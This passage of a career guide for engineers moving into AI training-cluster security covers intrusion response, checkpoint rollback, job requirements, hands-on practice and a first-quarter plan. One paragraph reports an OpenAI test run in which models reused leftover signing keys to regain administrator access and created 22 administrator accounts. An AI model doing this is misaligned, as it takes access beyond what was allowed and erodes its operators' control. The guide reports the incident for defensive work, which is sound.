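| When the job's processes end | Accelerator memory, open RDMA connections, running programs, temporary credentials |
| When the host restarts | The rest of host memory, including malicious code in the kernel |
| When someone reinstalls the host | Local disks and possibly altered firmware |

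Automatic recovery can destroy all of this evidence within minutes. Many training systems detect a failed host, restart it and send it for repair without human approval, so the engineer has to exclude the suspect host from automatic recovery first.

The next step is to freeze the job's processes on that host instead of ending them, so that they stop running but keep their memory, including what they hold on the accelerators. The team can then end the job on the other 2,047 hosts and bring in a spare, so the cluster doesn't have to wait for the investigation. Copying 2 TB of host memory at 2 GB/s takes about 17 minutes, and keeping all 16,384 GPUs idle for that long would cost $23,000 to $55,000. The copy may contain part of the model, so it needs the same protection as the weights. An attacker with root may also have altered the tools that make the copy, so the team should compare the results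 with logs from outside the host.

The commands for isolating a host are easy to confuse. In Kubernetes, "cordon" keeps new pods off a host but leaves existing ones running, while "drain" also removes the existing pods and much of the evidence with them. In Slurm, "drain" is more like the Kubernetes "cordon" and lets the current job finish. None of these commands changes the host's network access. The engineer also has to move the host to a quarantine partition, revoke its credentials and leave the power on. Once the evidence is safe, the host goes through the full reset procedure.

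### Choosing a checkpoint and resuming

The latest checkpoint is usually safe to use if the intruder could only read data. If the intruder could have changed the job's results, the team needs a checkpoint from before the intrusion, even when later ones have valid signatures.

The team should suspend automatic deletion of checkpoints as soon as the alarm comes in. Otherwise, a system that keeps hourly copies for only one day could delete the last clean one during the investigation.

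Next, the team looks for the earliest sign of the intruder in the logs and goes back to the last checkpoint before it. Each lost day of training costs between $2 million and $4.7 million at Gould's rates, so logs that narrow down the date can save more than they cost. If the logs don't go back far enough, the team has to either discard more work or accept some risk that the checkpoint is compromised. Replaying a few steps from a doubtful checkpoint and comparing the errors with the original records will reveal crude tampering, but probably not a backdoor that leaves the model's average performance unchanged.

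Before training resumes, the team should know how the intruder got in, even if the rest of the investigation is unfinished. If the intruder got in through a malicious library in the container image, restarting the job would run that library again on the replacement host. The team should search every other host for the same image, account and network connections, and replace any credential that the suspect host could have read.

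OpenAI's experience shows how easily something can be left behind. In one test run, models found signing keys and code that earlier runs had left in the package store's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. During the response, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, reinstalled the compromised hosts and began rebuilding the whole cluster. It reported on 23 July that all workloads using the affected family of models had shut down. Six days later, it found another checkpoint from that family still in use.

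## Preparing for the move and planning the first three months

Candidates don't need to master all of this before changing jobs. AI developers and GPU cloud providers mostly advertise for people with ordinary infrastructure security experience and treat knowledge of accelerators or fast networks as a bonus. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security and related work, which suggests that these employers are also short of such people.

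### What employers ask for

Two recent job advertisements cover infrastructure security broadly: OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, online in early September 2026, and one from Anthropic (2026), last published on 10 September. Four others are more specialised: CoreWeave's *Security Engineering Manager, Network Security* and *Staff Security Engineer, Firmware Security*, Anthropic's *Platform Hardware Security* (2026), and *Security Engineer, Bare Metal* (2026) from Fluidstack, which builds and runs data centres for AI companies.

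| Post | Date | Main requirements | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, infrastructure | Online September 2026 | Cloud platforms, company-owned data centres, familiarity with containers | None listed |
| Anthropic, security engineering | 10 September 2026 | Five years of building security systems, programming, cloud controls | Kubernetes security, SPIFFE, kernel-level monitoring, work with researchers |
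| CoreWeave, network | Undated, since closed | Routing, segmentation, networks with many customers | InfiniBand, programmable network cards, Kubernetes networking |
| CoreWeave, firmware | Early 2026 | Server firmware, BMCs, secure boot, attestation | GPUs, other accelerators, supercomputers |
| Anthropic, hardware | 17 July 2026 | Secure boot, attestation, firmware, low-level programming | AI infrastructure, supercomputers, large clouds |
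| Fluidstack, bare metal | 17 July 2026 | Linux hardening, network security, encryption, automation | BMC platforms, hardware roots of trust |

Five of the six advertisements name programming languages, usually Python, Go or Rust. All six ask for someone who can work closely with other engineering teams.

None of these job postings requires machine-learning experience. Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* also lists it as optional, although the engineer works inside research teams to test whether those teams could cope with extreme isolation. Candidates need only enough knowledge for "grounded conversations with researchers". Another version of the posting adds that they should be comfortable as the least expert person in a room of specialists. OpenAI's *Principal Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security* does ask for skill in using AI agents on security problems, but an engineer can learn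 that without knowing how to train a model.

Firmware jobs are harder for a cloud engineer to get. Anthropic's *Engineering Manager, Hardware Platform Security*, which a job site listed in late August 2026, requires at least ten years in systems security, including five on firmware, hardware or operating systems. Someone without that background has a better chance of getting a general infrastructure job and can learn about firmware there. The team hiring for Google DeepMind's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team* relies on Google's core infrastructure for system-level protection, so anyone who wants to secure Google's clusters would probably do better to look outside DeepMind.

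An online candidate guide that appears to be Anthropic's describes interviews on coding and system design, a presentation about a past project, two days of remote interviews, and reference checks. It doesn't list a machine-learning test. A good project to present would be a control that other engineers were glad to use. Fluidstack's ad for *Security Engineer, Cloud* lists experience with security tools that "engineers actually adopted". Anthropic's ad for *Data Center Security Engineer*, which appeared around the start of April 2026, lists a record of turning written procedures into technical controls.

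Pay depends heavily on the employer. For firmware security roles, CoreWeave offered $188,000 to $275,000 a year and Anthropic $320,000 to $405,000, before equity. Both CoreWeave posts involve information subject to US export controls, so some foreign applicants would need government authorisation.

Job advertisements describe an ideal candidate, but an employer may still use an "optional" skill to choose between two good applicants. At home, cloud engineers can start learning the skills that most of them lack.

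### Four starting points

Engineers who have made this move seem to have published little about it, so the following table is based on what the work involves. The last column is a quick self-test.

| Background | What to take on in the first week | Gap to close first | The engineer should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity | List every person and program that can read frontier weights, and mark the unused permissions | How a scheduler starts a job, and under whose account | Which files a malicious library could read from inside a Slurm job |
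| Network security | Scan the front-end network from the internet and from inside a job | RDMA and partition keys | How data can leave a host's memory without passing through its firewall |
| Detection and response | Find out which logs exist, how long the company keeps them and who may stop a run | How a healthy training run behaves | Why one slow host delays thousands of others |
| Platform or Kubernetes security | List privileged containers and everyone who can change network policies | The hardware under the container, including BMCs and firmware | What an intruder with root could leave behind after a reinstallation |

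None of the first-week tasks change the cluster's settings, because a newcomer doesn't yet know which jobs depend on them. Even a port scan can disrupt a fragile service, so the engineer should schedule scans with the people who run the service.

People from platform security probably have the easiest start. In *Infrastructure Security*, CoreWeave looks for at least three years of securing Kubernetes clusters in production and experience with certificates and mutual TLS. Detection engineers need some of the same knowledge. OpenAI wants them to have built detections from cluster telemetry and to know how containers, hosts and control planes commonly fail.

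### Practice that needs little hardware

An engineer can close much of each gap with a laptop and less than $100. The costs below are rough estimates.

An engineer can practice with RDMA for free, because Linux includes a driver, often called Soft-RoCE, that runs it over an ordinary network card. The engineer installs the driver on two virtual machines, runs an RDMA write test between them and records the traffic on UDP port 4791. The test program prints the memory key and address it uses, and both also appear unencrypted in the recorded packets, where anyone who captures the traffic can read them. A host firewall can block this traffic because the driver uses the kernel's network code, but it can't block traffic from a real RDMA card, which bypasses that code.

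A free program called ibsim simulates the management side of an InfiniBand network on one Linux machine. The engineer describes a few switches and hosts in a text file, starts OpenSM, an open-source subnet manager, and creates partitions for two jobs. The engineer then reads each host's partition table, deliberately makes every host a full member of the default partition, and finds the change in the tables. This gives practice with configuration, but the simulator carries no data, so it can't show a switch dropping a forbidden packet.

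**Attesting one GPU** takes an afternoon and costs perhaps $20 to $50. The engineer rents a machine with a GPU in confidential-computing mode, which many cheaper providers don't offer, then requests a signed report and verifies it. Verifying the same report against a different challenge should fail. Repeating the test with the machine's internet access blocked shows which outside services the verifier needs, so the engineer is less likely to block them by mistake on a large cluster.

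**A sharded checkpoint (free).** A sharded checkpoint is split across several files, with each process writing its own part. Using PyTorch on a laptop, the engineer can save a model of 10 million parameters, which takes up less than 200 MB, from four processes and restore it with two. Deleting one file should make the next restore fail, but changing a single byte may not, so a checkpoint can load successfully and still be wrong. The engineer can also check whether the index file uses pickle.

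For a few dollars, an engineer can measure how a monitoring agent affects a two-node job. Two rented machines with dedicated processor cores repeat a fixed calculation and wait for each other after every step. The engineer times 10,000 steps without the agent and 10,000 with it on one machine, then repeats both runs because rented machines vary in speed. At a tenth of a second per step, each run takes about 17 minutes. An agent that stalls its host once a minute will delay about 17 steps in a run, which hardly changes the average. On a cluster with the same agent on thousands of hosts, the stalls could delay nearly every step. The exercise teaches engineers to look at the slowest steps and count stalls per minute.

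Engineers with a cloud identity background can also install Slurm on the two virtual machines and submit a job that lists every file it can read, which is usually more files than they expect.

### The first three months in order

| Weeks | Work | Evidence that the step is done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Sit with researchers and watch a run | A researcher confirms the engineer's drawing of one job, from submission to checkpoint |
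| 3 to 4 | Map owners and data flows | A named person has accepted responsibility for each layer, and 30 random connections from the flow logs all appear on the map |
| 5 to 6 | Close exposed services | New scans from the internet, a job and a neighbouring host find only approved ports |
| 7 to 9 | Shorten the list of accounts that can read weights | The list is shorter, removed accounts fail when tested, and approved jobs still run |
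| 10 to 13 | Start on the fabric and firmware | The team has firmware versions read from the devices, results of isolation tests on spare hosts, and an owner and date for each fault |

The engineer should watch a run first, because researchers rarely write down what they do when something breaks. The engineer should see at least one restart and ask which dates in the next three months the team can't lose. Anthropic has its Security Labs engineers keep a register of the problems that isolation causes researchers. A newcomer can do something similar from the first day, noting each delay, its length and whether a security control caused it. After three months, the notes will show whether the new controls slowed research.

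Finding out which team is responsible for each part of a cluster can take longer than mapping its machines. At Anthropic, for example, the Node Infra team provisions accelerators from cloud providers and the company's own data centres, and automates their repair, according to an Anthropic advertisement. The data-centre security team is responsible for everything from the building up to the booted server. A change to how repaired servers rejoin a cluster would therefore need the agreement of at least two teams. At a smaller company, one person may be responsible for all of this.

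The data map should start with the weights and follow every connection to the places that store or use them. If a tenth of all connections were missing from the map, the random check of 30 connections in the table would reveal at least one of them 96 percent of the time.

Exposed services come before permissions because an attacker who can run code through an open service can use the identity of a job that is allowed to read the model weights. The timetable is for ordinary cases, so if the engineer finds a service on the internet that lets anyone run code, its owner should close it the same day, even in the first week.

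The engineer can remove accounts from the access list in small batches, starting with automated accounts that haven't read any weights recently. For each batch, someone on call should be able to restore access within minutes. If a removal turns out to be a mistake, a researcher will then lose a few minutes instead of a night's work, and people will object less to the next batch.

Each of these steps needs more evidence than a written rule. Anthropic acknowledged in its data-centre advertisement that many of its security rules still depended on people following procedures. It wants systems that don't let a machine pass a check on an operator's word alone. A newcomer can apply the same standard by trying a forbidden action and keeping the log entry that shows it failed.

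The fabric and firmware work won't be finished in three months. It needs spare hosts, maintenance windows and answers from manufacturers, so the engineer should ask for these in the first month. Anthropic has given itself until July 2027 to complete most of a long list of security improvements, including those to platform security. On a rented cluster, much of this work is getting written answers and test results from the provider.

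By the end of the third month, management should also know which risks remain, who has accepted them and until when. Anthropic expects its hardware security manager to recommend whether to use a new platform based on limited, known risks, without waiting for perfection. This approach is sensible for a newcomer too, because otherwise the company usually uses the platform anyway and nobody records the risk.

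Anthropic's hardening drive gives some idea of how fast a company can move. The drive began in early April 2026. Anthropic paused most new product features and moved some researchers to security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. One new engineer can't do as much in the same time. If management expects that, the engineer should ask for more people or fewer tasks.

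### Three mistakes newcomers make

Researchers held to production rules may stop asking for exceptions even though they haven't adapted, and the security team can at first mistake the drop in requests for success. The engineer should compare the number of requests with the number of active projects and check the company's spending for cloud accounts that the security team doesn't manage. If the number of projects is growing while requests fall, the engineer should sit with the researchers again.

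Employers know this problem. Fluidstack's *Network Security Engineer* (2026) asks for someone who has worked with network engineers "without becoming the department of no". Anthropic warns its data-centre engineers against creating friction that people will work around. Before a new rule takes effect, the engineer can check it against last month's jobs. The rule isn't ready if it would have stopped a third of the legitimate ones.

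Someone used to cloud networks, where the provider has already separated the customers, can easily make the mistake of trusting the back-end network because it's private. A common sign is a network diagram that shows the whole back-end network as a single box marked "internal". Another is that nobody knows who receives the subnet manager's alerts, or whether it sends any. Even if the network has no internet connection, it isn't protected from an attacker already running a job on the cluster.

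Fluidstack wants its network security engineers to build detection for training networks as well as ordinary ones. CoreWeave expected its network security manager to help define the security model for InfiniBand, which suggests that even a company that rents out such networks was still working on that model. A newcomer who meets resistance can ask for a short test of whether two spare hosts in different projects can exchange data. If they can, the result will persuade people faster than a diagram.

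An engineer can tell from the inventory when firmware has been left to the vendor. Each device is listed as "vendor managed", but nobody can name the person at the vendor or the running firmware version. The version numbers in the inventory come from the purchase order. A replacement network card runs different firmware from its neighbours, and security notices go to the address of someone who left last year. The engineer can check all this in a day by choosing ten devices and asking who would install an urgent fix on each, and how soon.

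Fluidstack calls BMCs "one of the most under-defended surfaces in the industry", yet it lists experience with BMC platforms only as a bonus, perhaps because few applicants have it. Anthropic has gone further than most companies by advertising for engineers to build its own BMC firmware, including for GPU servers. Few companies could justify doing that, but any company can keep its own list of approved firmware versions, subscribe to the manufacturers' security notices and set a deadline for urgent fixes. If the provider controls the firmware, the contract should include that deadline.
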